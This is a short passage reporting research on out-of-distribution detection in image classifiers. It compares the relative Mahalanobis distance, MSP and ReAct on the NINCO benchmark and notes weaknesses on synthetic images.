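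Bitterwolf and colleagues tested distance-based detectors on more networks. On NINCO, the relative Mahalanobis distance outperformed MSP for most of these networks, while ReAct did not. However, the relative Mahalanobis distance had weaknesses on their synthetic images, so a detector that handles near-OOD photographs well can still accept inputs that a person would easily reject.
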